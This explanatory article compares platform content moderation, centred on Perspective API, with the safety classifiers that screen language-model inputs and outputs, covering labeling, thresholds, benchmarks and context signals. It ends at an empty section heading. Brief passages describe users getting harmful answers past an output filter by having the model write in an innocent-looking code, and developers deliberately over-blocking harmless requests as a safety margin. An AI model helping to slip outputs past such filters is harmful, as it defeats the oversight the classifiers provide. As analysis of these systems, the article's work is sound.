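# What Social-Media Content Moderation Teaches About Safety Classifiers for Language Models

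## How platform moderation and language-model guard layers work

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on posts that break them. Large platforms have too many posts for human moderators to check alone, so since about 2017 they have relied on classifiers, programs that take a piece of content and return a label or a score for how likely it is to break a given rule. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since added a similar guard layer, a set of separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Each classifier assesses whether a request, an answer or an action breaks the company's behavior policy, the written rules on what the AI system may do.

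Social-media platforms began moderating content several years before developers built guard layers for language models, and they made many of their mistakes in public. How much developers can learn from those mistakes depends on how similar the two systems are, and the easiest way to compare them is to follow one item through each.

### A comment on a platform

Suppose a reader comments under a news article that only an idiot would believe it. How the platform handles the comment depends first on a rule. At a large platform, a policy team writes that rule well in advance. *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (Winder, Marsden and Rotundo, 2023) describes the rest of the process, based on interviews with platforms and moderation vendors for the British communications regulator Ofcom. Trained annotators, with help from specialists such as psychologists, label examples by hand, and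 the classifiers learn from those labels. When the comment arrives, it runs through a series of models, each of which may attach a tag such as insult or spam, and ordinary business logic turns the tags into a decision. The largest platforms act on billions of events a day, so they try to avoid running every check on some content, and they give a message to a small private group lower priority than a public post.

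The decision usually depends on a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Suppose the classifier gives our comment 0.72 for insult, on a scale from 0 to 1. A site that blocks everything above 0.9 and publishes everything below 0.5 would send it to a human moderator. Most of the companies that Winder and colleagues interviewed keep a middle band like this for cases where the model is "unsure". Widening the band reduces the classifier's mistakes, but the platform must pay more moderators, and no platform employs enough to review every case the classifier might get wrong. Some platforms rely mainly on data about the post and its author rather than on the text, because someone whose posts moderators have removed before will probably write another one like them.

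If the moderator removes the comment, its author can usually appeal. The platform's overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that it reverses. The platform also counts the removal in its transparency report, a regular public account of how many enforcement actions it took and on what grounds. To measure the classifier's error rate, the platform sends a sample of its decisions to human reviewers. Winder and colleagues put the word "true" in quotation marks when they discuss these measurements, because moderators' decisions are also opinions and can differ. Developers retrain the models at intervals ranging from an hour to a year, partly because people who want to evade a filter quickly learn how.

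### Perspective API

The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, which Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, presented it as help for news organizations, which found that sorting through millions of comments took too much money, labor and time. Many had closed their comment sections. Other programs send Perspective a short text, and it returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which roughly means being rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. This definition has drawn heavy criticism. The site that requested the score decides how to use it.

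Perspective API was free and easy to use, and it responded in about a tenth of a second. It eventually supported 18 languages, and the New York Times, Vox Media and others used it in their comment systems. In February 2021, Jigsaw announced that the service was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021), which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives as its peak.

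Researchers also adopted Perspective, a tool for newspaper comment sections, and it became a standard part of evaluating language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective and sorted 223 of them by use. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion. The other 90 used it in language-model development, with 29 using it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate models, mostly by scoring their output.

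Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's ratings of 5.9 million text snippets to keep the scores available for study.

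### A request to a guarded model

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a developer can moderate a generative model: changing the training data, adding controls inside the model (such as further training on human feedback), and filtering its inputs and outputs. The guard layer is the third of these. Hao and colleagues preferred to study filters because a developer can change a filter without retraining the model.

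When a chemist asks Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, for help designing a molecule, the process also starts with a written rule. Anthropic calls its rules for a classifier a constitution and uses them to generate the classifier's training data. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates how much the wording matters. For Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are allowed and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests.

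The chemist's request then goes through the input check. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document the chemist never opened can set one off. If none fires, the model begins to answer while a second check runs. One design from Anthropic, the exchange classifier, scores the answer together with the request, a few tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and can stop the answer before it is finished. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced this design because some users had got harmful answers past an output filter by having the model write in a code that looked innocent without the question.

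A classifier may well fire on a molecular design request. If it does, the system hands the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, which answers instead. The chemist gets a notice and a label on the reply, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the chemist switches back. Offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, while the system blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. A user who thinks the classifier was wrong can rephrase the request or send feedback, and an organization that does legitimate life-science research can apply for access with looser safeguards.

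Fallback has no close counterpart on a platform, where a post either appears or does not, though showing a post to fewer people is perhaps the nearest equivalent. Fallback is easier on the user than a refusal, but it complicates outside testing of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

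Besides requests and answers, guard layers can screen the steps a model takes when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions for anything unauthorized and can halt the task. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If a program is calling the model directly, the task just stops.

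| Step | Comment on a platform | Request to a guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Community guidelines | Behavior policy |
| What the classifier scores | A finished post, sometimes with data about its author | The request and attached material, then the answer as it forms |
| Unclear cases | Often a human moderator | Often a larger, slower model |
| Possible outcomes | Publish, remove, hold for review | Answer, block, fall back, pause an agent |
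| Recourse | Appeal | Rephrase, send feedback, apply for wider access |
| Public record | Transparency report | Figures in company papers and announcements |

### Measuring the errors

Platform moderation systems and language-model guard layers both make mistakes by over-blocking, which stops permitted content, and under-blocking, which lets violating content through. Four numbers describe how often these mistakes happen. An invented example of 10,000 requests, of which 100 break the rules, shows how the numbers relate.

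| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are violations, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 90 of 189, or about 48%. More than half of the flagged items are therefore permitted, even though the classifier flags only 1% of permitted items.

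Published figures do not always match one of these four. The newest guard system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, against 0.38% for its predecessor. This flag rate counts both correct and mistaken flags, so it sets an upper limit on the share of traffic flagged by mistake but does not measure recall. The platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed tended to aim for about 95% on measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, though some deployed models with scores in the 70s.

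Some of the false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin," meaning that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### The guard classifiers of 2026

The oldest design, which Perspective uses, is a fairly small model trained on thousands of labeled examples to distinguish content that breaks a policy from content that doesn't. The classifiers behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that other companies can call, work the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

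A second family consists of small language models trained further to give safety verdicts. Many developers publish these as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists the main ones and shows how fast their training sets have grown. Meta's first Llama Guard (2023) was trained on 13,997 examples, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) on 1.19 million, and YuFeng-XGuard (2026) on 2.8 million. Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (Nemotron) have also published guard models.

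Some newer models take the policy itself as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict, so developers can revise the rules without retraining the model. NVIDIA's nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b is a much smaller reasoning model for similar work. But OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Safety reasoning also took as much as 16% of all computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

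Probes, by contrast, add almost no computation, because they reuse numbers the model already produces. While a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds up the products to get one score per token, and averages the scores over the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens, the result is (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the activations at token j and w is the weights. One harmful sentence in a long document hardly changes this average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore tried designs that take the highest score instead. Google DeepMind now runs probes on its own model, Gemini, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

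Companies combine these designs. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a full language model for a decision. The middle range corresponds to the platform's "unsure" band, with a language model in place of the moderator. The combination used the language model for fewer than a tenth of prompts, yet missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Anthropic and OpenAI also use a first screen that takes little compute and a second that takes more. In one version of Anthropic's system, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

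The two broadest recent comparisons give very different impressions of how well these systems work. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On plainly worded requests and answers, the best specialized classifiers caught 93–96% of the harmful items, about as many as the best general-purpose language models that were simply asked for a verdict. The typical specialized system was about five times faster, but general-purpose models mostly did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a request to get it past the safeguards. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models and found that recall, the share of harmful items caught, ranged from 84% for Qwen3Guard to 25% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 16% for a small hate-speech detector.

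The tests probably explain much of the gap. Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of their moderation test sets, which raises every system's score. Harsh and colleagues took 85% of their items from a collection of web text labeled with Perspective scores, and counted a text as unsafe if any of seven scores passed 0.5. A guard model whose policy permits swearing would do badly on that test. The five leading models reached 86–95% recall on the items labeled by human annotators, but 62–80% on the Perspective-labeled ones. Harsh and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler content, which may be part of the reason. Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on how the testers counted its middle verdict, "controversial". If they had counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 47% and its rank to tenth. Neither comparison covers Anthropic's classifiers, which outsiders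 cannot run separately, so the evidence on those comes mainly from Anthropic.

### Who has compared the two fields

In 2023, Hao and colleagues at Google Research applied the term "content moderation" to image generators and repeated a warning from platform moderation that filters may fall hardest on content about groups that already face discrimination. They also saw a limit to the comparison, because the usual fairness measures for classifiers assume that each item has a right answer, while a request for a picture of a chief executive has many acceptable results. This objection applies more to the generator than to the filter, which still has to return a yes or a no. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard for both kinds of moderation, including chatbot conversations and gaming-forum posts that discuss cheating.

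People who ran moderation at platforms have also argued that AI companies can learn from that work. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on experience at TikTok and as a director of trust and safety, the industry's name for this work, at the games company Rockstar. Vykhrest lists five lessons: safety teams need social as well as technical expertise; safety should be part of the design from the start, because adding it later costs more and works less well; companies should disclose failures before someone leaks them; they should prepare for unforeseen harms; and the people most likely to be harmed should help design the protections. Members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, have also made proposals for AI companies.

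Vykhrest's lessons are about organizations and rest more on experience than on measurement. They would apply to almost any risky consumer technology, so they are hard to dispute but of little use to an engineer who has to set a threshold. Vykhrest also names differences that limit how far the lessons carry over. AI systems generate content and take actions, while social media mostly amplified what users wrote, and the company that builds a model is often not the one that offers it to the public. It is therefore more useful to ask, for each part of a moderation system, whether what the platforms learned holds for guard classifiers in full, in part or not at all. These parts include the labels, inputs, thresholds, human reviewers and published numbers.

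## What the classifier is trained to detect

A classifier learns to reproduce its training labels. If the labels reflect a slightly different standard from the one the rule's writers intended, the classifier applies that standard to every item it scores. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as toxicity, hate speech or harm, but someone has to label each example yes or no before training can begin.

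### How Perspective got its labels

Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably drive people out of a discussion. Taken literally, this definition requires a comment to meet both conditions.

The people who labeled the training data worked from different wording. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs the labeling process from interviews, documentation and public code. Jigsaw had workers on the site Crowdflower rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", so either condition was enough. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Perspective therefore learned from labels that did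 not match the definition its users read.

A comment saying that only an idiot would believe an article is rude, but newspaper readers have seen worse and may well stay in the discussion. The comment is therefore a doubtful case under the public definition but toxic under the instructions. A polite comment arguing that women are unsuited to a profession could also count as toxic under the instructions, because it might drive women out of the discussion.

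The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site. Because some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty and others stay to watch or join in, a rater who has to predict what "people" will do is guessing.

At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Merging hides a lot of disagreement. In the dataset behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), 85% of comments drew some disagreement, though this counts any difference, including over whether participants would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. Even when everyone called a comment toxic, they differed over whether it was, say, a threat or an insult. Some disagreement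 comes from carelessness. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabeled 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's public competitions and found that five separate labels per post were enough to help distinguish real differences of opinion from mistakes, which a single merged label cannot do.

A second set of Perspective models was trained on 16 million moderated comments from the New York Times, going back to 2007. The paper's moderators had tagged the comments for their own use, years before anyone thought of training a classifier on those tags. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most comments under one broad tag, "inflammatory", and would probably have used finer tags had they known the tags would train a classifier. Other news sites now use the resulting "likely to reject" score, and so adopt the Times's idea of a good comment.

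### Toxicity, hate speech and incivility

Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, while toxicity covers rudeness of any kind. Swearing at a referee is toxic but attacks no group, and a polite argument that a minority should lose the vote can be hate speech without being rude. Perspective has a separate "identity attack" score that is closer to hate speech, so *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses it. But Hartmann and colleagues found that other researchers use the general toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference.

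*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) measured the civility of American legislators' posts with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data. The paper explicitly assumes that a toxicity classifier could reasonably be expected to pick up political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) tested this idea directly for Perspective by comparing its scores on congressional tweets with the judgments of human coders. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

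F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either is low. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, precision was 48% and recall 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.62. A classifier gets an F1 of 0.33 if it catches a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags are right. It gets about the same score if it catches 90% of the uncivil tweets and a fifth of its flags are right.

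F1 also tends to fall when violations are rare, so 0.33 is not directly comparable with the 95% that platforms told Winder and colleagues they aim for. Still, a poor threshold cannot explain the result, because the researchers tried every threshold. Perspective's ranking of the tweets differed too much from the coders'. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) had found a similar problem with television news. People who rated a month of three American news programs saw clear differences in civility between them, but Perspective could not reliably tell the programs apart, and its scores were mostly noise between civil and borderline.

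Some researchers now write their own definition and give it to a language model. In a study of tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2022, Motte kept Perspective as the main measure but added a model with a custom definition that excludes respectful criticism. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used a written scale from 0 to 3, on which criticism of a policy scores 0 if it contains no insults or contempt. In principle, the measurement then matches the definition.

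### Labeling, filtering and grading with one tool

In a comment section, a faulty label can get someone's post removed. Perspective's errors had wider effects once language-model developers adopted it, because they used it at several stages of the same development process.

Suppose Perspective gives a high toxicity score to a harmless way of speaking. A developer who filters training text with Perspective removes that speech from the corpus, so the language model sees little of it. Another team trains its own toxicity classifier on Perspective's scores, and the classifier learns the same error. If both teams then use Perspective to test their systems, the language model scores well on safety because it rarely produces the speech in question, and the classifier scores well because it agrees with Perspective. The original error improves both results, so neither test reveals it.

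Hartmann and colleagues document each of these steps. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text this way. RealToxicityPrompts, an influential collection of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text, used Perspective for its labels, and researchers later graded models with the same tool. They often converted its scores to a yes or no using a cutoff, such as 0.7, that they didn't explain or didn't report. Perspective also changed over time without notice, which made old and new grades hard to compare.

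The logic is sound, since no instrument can reveal its own errors. How much damage the circularity did is less clear. A developer who filtered with Perspective but had people grade the output would have avoided it. The survey of 241 papers does not trace a single error from a training corpus to a published safety score, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the circularity is qualitative. They recommend that nobody grade a system with the tool that labeled its training data.

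### Where guard classifiers get their labels

Developers of guard classifiers usually start from a taxonomy, a fixed list of kinds of harm. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) builds one into its model and uses it to classify both users' prompts and the answers to them. Users of the model can also supply different categories. There is no standard list. *LLM Safety Overview*, a tutorial for developers, says there are "too many non-standard taxonomies" and cites one with 314 separate risks. The tutorial's sample instructions for a guard model list category names such as "Harassment" and "Threat" without defining them, followed by a conversation to judge. The model therefore has to rely on whatever it learned about harassment in training.

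Some developers still use people to label the data. According to *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024), Meta's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, labeled the data for the first Llama Guard. Such a team probably agrees more on what the rules mean than thousands of anonymous workers do, but it also represents fewer points of view.

Other papers use language models to label the data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and merged their mismatched categories into 15, for example by joining "hate speech" with "discrimination". Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then relabeled the items. The paper kept a label when all three models agreed on both the verdict and the category, as they did for 20,133 items.

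A third method is to generate the examples from a written set of rules, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its first system of this kind. The constitution lists categories of harmful and harmless content. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests writes queries in each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and train the classifier on the result.

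*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight guard, adds that the rules must name the legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism or support for victims. Its developers use these uses to generate harmless prompts that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. Intent was a weak point in platform moderation too. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* notes that platforms' policies often depend on what the author meant, but abuse-detection models typically aren't built to capture it.

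Generated examples don't need ten raters to judge whether each text is harmful, because the label comes from the instruction used to produce the text. The labels therefore depend on how the generating model interprets the rules, rather than on how raters do. If the model misinterprets a category, the same error will run through all the examples in that category, whereas ten careless raters would make different mistakes.

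### Seven systems, the same sentences

If developers define and label harm differently, their classifiers should disagree. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested this for hate speech. Each hateful sentence combined the word "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of about 55 hateful phrases, and in most cases a call to exclude or harm the group. They used every combination once, which made 958,500 sentences, and added about 379,000 positive and neutral ones as a control. Seven systems scored the sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective.

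The average score on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, with GPT-4o at 0.57 and Mistral Large at 0.80. The systems' scores differed more for some groups than for others, and their standard deviation was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

These averages probably overstate the disagreement. The scores are not on a common scale. Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences scoring above 0.63 and OpenAI's those above 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would count as hate speech for OpenAI but not for Mistral. Fasching and Lelkes also treated Perspective's toxicity score as a hate-speech score, the same substitution that failed on congressional tweets.

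The control sentences are better evidence, because the systems often scored them at opposite ends of the scale. Some of these sentences praised a group but named it with a slur. When the slur was against Black people, Claude gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.02 to 0.14. For praise of "alt-right members", Mistral's service averaged 0.96 and GPT-4o averaged zero. No choice of threshold would reconcile these scores. Claude treated the slur as hateful regardless of context, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise.

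Either position is defensible, and a platform's policy team would have to choose one. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so the study shows how far systems diverge when no one has chosen a definition for them. It doesn't show which system is right, but the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers are now comparing the scores with human judgments. The models tested are also old, and the test sentences were assembled from templates, so they lack the hints and in-jokes of real abuse.

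### Whether guard benchmarks repeat the circle

Guard developers test their classifiers on labeled benchmarks, and some of those labels come from sources closely tied to the classifiers themselves. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) needed a test set that fitted the categories of Llama Guard 3. None existed, so the researchers generated one from those categories and kept only the examples on which at least two of three language models confirmed the intended labels. This filter produces clean data but removes many of the cases a classifier is likely to get wrong. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) includes a guard from the Aegis project in a comparison that uses Aegis data as one of its eight benchmarks. The researchers chose this overlap deliberately, as a test on familiar material, and disclosed it, but a reader who sees only the ranking could easily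 miss it.

Mismatched definitions are a more common problem. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a guard for Polish, explains that the developers of IBM's Granite Guardian treat anything a benchmark labels unsafe as a violation and score every model against that label, whatever the model's own policy forbids. A guard with no category for copyright then loses points for letting through a request for pirated software. The Bielik team instead had people judge each flagged text under the definition of the model being scored. This measures precision fairly, but people judged only texts that at least one model had flagged, so violations that every model missed went uncounted.

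The benchmark's answer may also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a sample of its classifier's errors on five benchmarks and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or mistaken labels. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, but the explanation is plausible. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) points out that HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, sorts them into seven categories without written boundaries. Popular testing tools incorporate HarmBench, so companies that use those tools also adopt its unwritten boundaries.

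The lesson about circularity applies in part. No single guard holds the position Perspective once did, and developers test on many datasets with different origins, so one tool's mistakes are less likely to go unnoticed in every test. But Perspective is still used as a source of answers, as in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. Language models from a few companies also now write the examples, label them and check the labels, so testing on several benchmarks will not expose any bias those models share.

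*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found such a bias in seven language models from six developers. The study had the models label news comments for toxicity, the task of Perspective's successors, and compared their labels with those of crowd workers. All seven models over-flagged comments that address someone as "you". Claude Haiku 5.5, using the crowd workers' definitions, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

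Haiku over-flagged comments that used "you", and replies deep in a thread address people more often. Its labels therefore showed discussions becoming more toxic as they went on, while the crowd's labels showed a slight decline. The usual check, overall agreement with the crowd, did not catch this. In one comparison, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did, but only Gemma got the trend right. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations with chatbots, so this bias may not affect guard classifiers much. But they could have similar biases, and a benchmark that reports one overall figure would miss them.

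### Whether written rules settle the matter

The obvious fix for vague labels is a more precise rule. Berlin and Swanda of Cisco tested this on harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. For each category, they wrote a constitution with criteria, exclusions and worked examples. The one for harassment was more than 300 lines long. They then had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the full constitution. With the paragraph, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the constitution, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000.

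People benefited less from the long document. Three human annotators who had the full constitution for non-violent crime failed to agree unanimously on 30.1% of 392 HarmBench items, compared with 8.4% for three language models. Many annotators filed an item under a neighboring category without considering others, or reacted to a death threat without making the required check for a real target. Nobody can keep 300 lines in mind for every category at once. Small models also did poorly. GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed about ten times as often as the larger models, which matters because guard classifiers are often small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, though also fairly small, mostly matched the large models.

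These results show that detailed rules make labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Berlin and Swanda look for disagreements between models and revise the document until the disagreements disappear, so their method is designed to produce agreement. They tested on data they had not used for the revisions, and they use models from different companies to avoid shared biases. That precaution has limits, though, because the bias toward "you" appeared in models from six developers. Yue and Vance used short definitions, so it is unclear whether a 300-line document would have removed the bias.

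The finding that hate speech has clear boundaries also calls for some caution. Different definitions of hate speech led to different labels for only 3 to 20 of every 1,000 HarmBench items, but HarmBench has no hate-speech category, so few of its items are likely to have tested the boundary. The systems disagreed about the praise containing slurs, which did test it.

Someone still has to decide what the rule should be. At Cisco, the public description of harassment, the reviewers' handbook and the instructions in the software contradicted each other on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. Each annotator or model had been answering that question separately, and nobody could see the answers. The team debated it and wrote down a single ruling, which critics could read and dispute if the company published it. The wording of a rule can have large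 effects, as Anthropic found when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules.

So explicit rules remove much of the inconsistency and shift the dispute to how the rules are written. This improves on Perspective, whose users could not see that "or otherwise" had replaced an "and". But explicit rules also give their drafters more power. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when a guard model takes a policy as input, whoever writes the policy now decides what counts as harm, and that developers track changes to these policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its models.

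## What the classifier can see and whom it judges

A classifier can apply a rule only to what it receives. Whether "only an idiot would believe that" is abuse depends on who wrote it, to whom and after what, and the sentence contains none of this. Platforms learned to add such information from outside the text. A guard layer has only some of this information, but it can also read the internal workings of the language model that writes the answers, which no platform can do with its users.

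### From the text of a post to the behavior around it

Perspective received only a short text, so a sentence got the same score whether it was sent to a friend or a stranger. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. It did worst where the meaning depended on context. It rated counterspeech, in which people answer hateful posts, as hateful. It penalized reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, and it missed hate speech that a reader can recognize only with background knowledge.

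Text is also a weak signal because its author can change it. In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative-AI team who now works at the evaluation company Forum AI recalls how fast people adapted. They misspelled slurs, put text inside images and used code words that changed every week. Moderation teams therefore came to rely on behavior. A misinformation classifier might barely use a post's content and mainly track how fast, and in what pattern, accounts reshared it. Making a thousand coordinated accounts look unconnected is much harder than respelling a word. Decisions based on behavior were also easier to defend in public, because the platform could object to how a message spread without judging the opinion in it.

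The essay gives no figures for how much more reliable these signals were. Measuring a post's spread means waiting for it to spread, and looking for coordination misses people who share a false story on their own because they believe it. Account history is available earlier, which may be why some of the platforms that Winder and colleagues interviewed relied on it heavily.

Platforms also intervened more readily when they recommended a post to new people than when users had chosen to follow its source, and more readily still when many people might see it.

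### Which of these signals a guard layer has

A guard layer usually has more text than Perspective did, because it can read the whole conversation. A question about a colleague's working hours is more worrying after an hour of threats against that colleague. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company carries such context across separate chats. When a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others, a model writes a short factual note, a "safety summary", which OpenAI keeps for a limited time. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations if it is relevant.

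In the company's tests of cases that developed over several conversations, these changes raised the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors could matter a good deal because a false note about someone can affect a later conversation, and that person may not know why.

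Guard layers also have access to account history. OpenAI makes its Astra model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company may also ban a violent user's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones.

Some misuse, like coordinated resharing, becomes visible only across many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and collect its answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, and a classifier reading them one at a time might have flagged few of them.

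These signals are available to whoever runs the accounts. A business that uses an open-weight guard model with its own chatbot gets a classifier that reads text, but it must build any user tracking itself.

A guard layer gets little information from anyone but the user. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* points out that most conversations with a chatbot involve one user and one AI, so there is no resharing to measure. There are also no bystanders to report harm. If a social-media platform's classifier misses a threat, the person threatened may report it, but someone who receives a scam message written with a chatbot never sees the chat that produced it. The user who asked for the message has no reason to complain. Users do complain when a guard blocks a harmless request, so a developer who relies on feedback will hear far more about over-blocking than under-blocking.

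Companies have partial substitutes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners, public sources and the company's own detection tools among the ways its investigators find misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that the company used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Such investigations probably work better against organized operations than against a single user's harmful request, which leaves little for an outsider to find.

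| Signal | Platform | Guard layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text | The thread, though Perspective did not use it | The conversation, attached files, sometimes notes on earlier chats |
| Account history | Yes | Yes, for the company that runs the accounts |
| Patterns across accounts | Coordinated posting and resharing | Coordinated requests |
| Reports from other people | Yes, from anyone who sees the post | Few, mostly from partners and investigators |
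| Audience and speed of sharing | Yes | No |
| The author's internal workings | No | The model's activations and written reasoning |

### Therapy transcripts and three moderation systems

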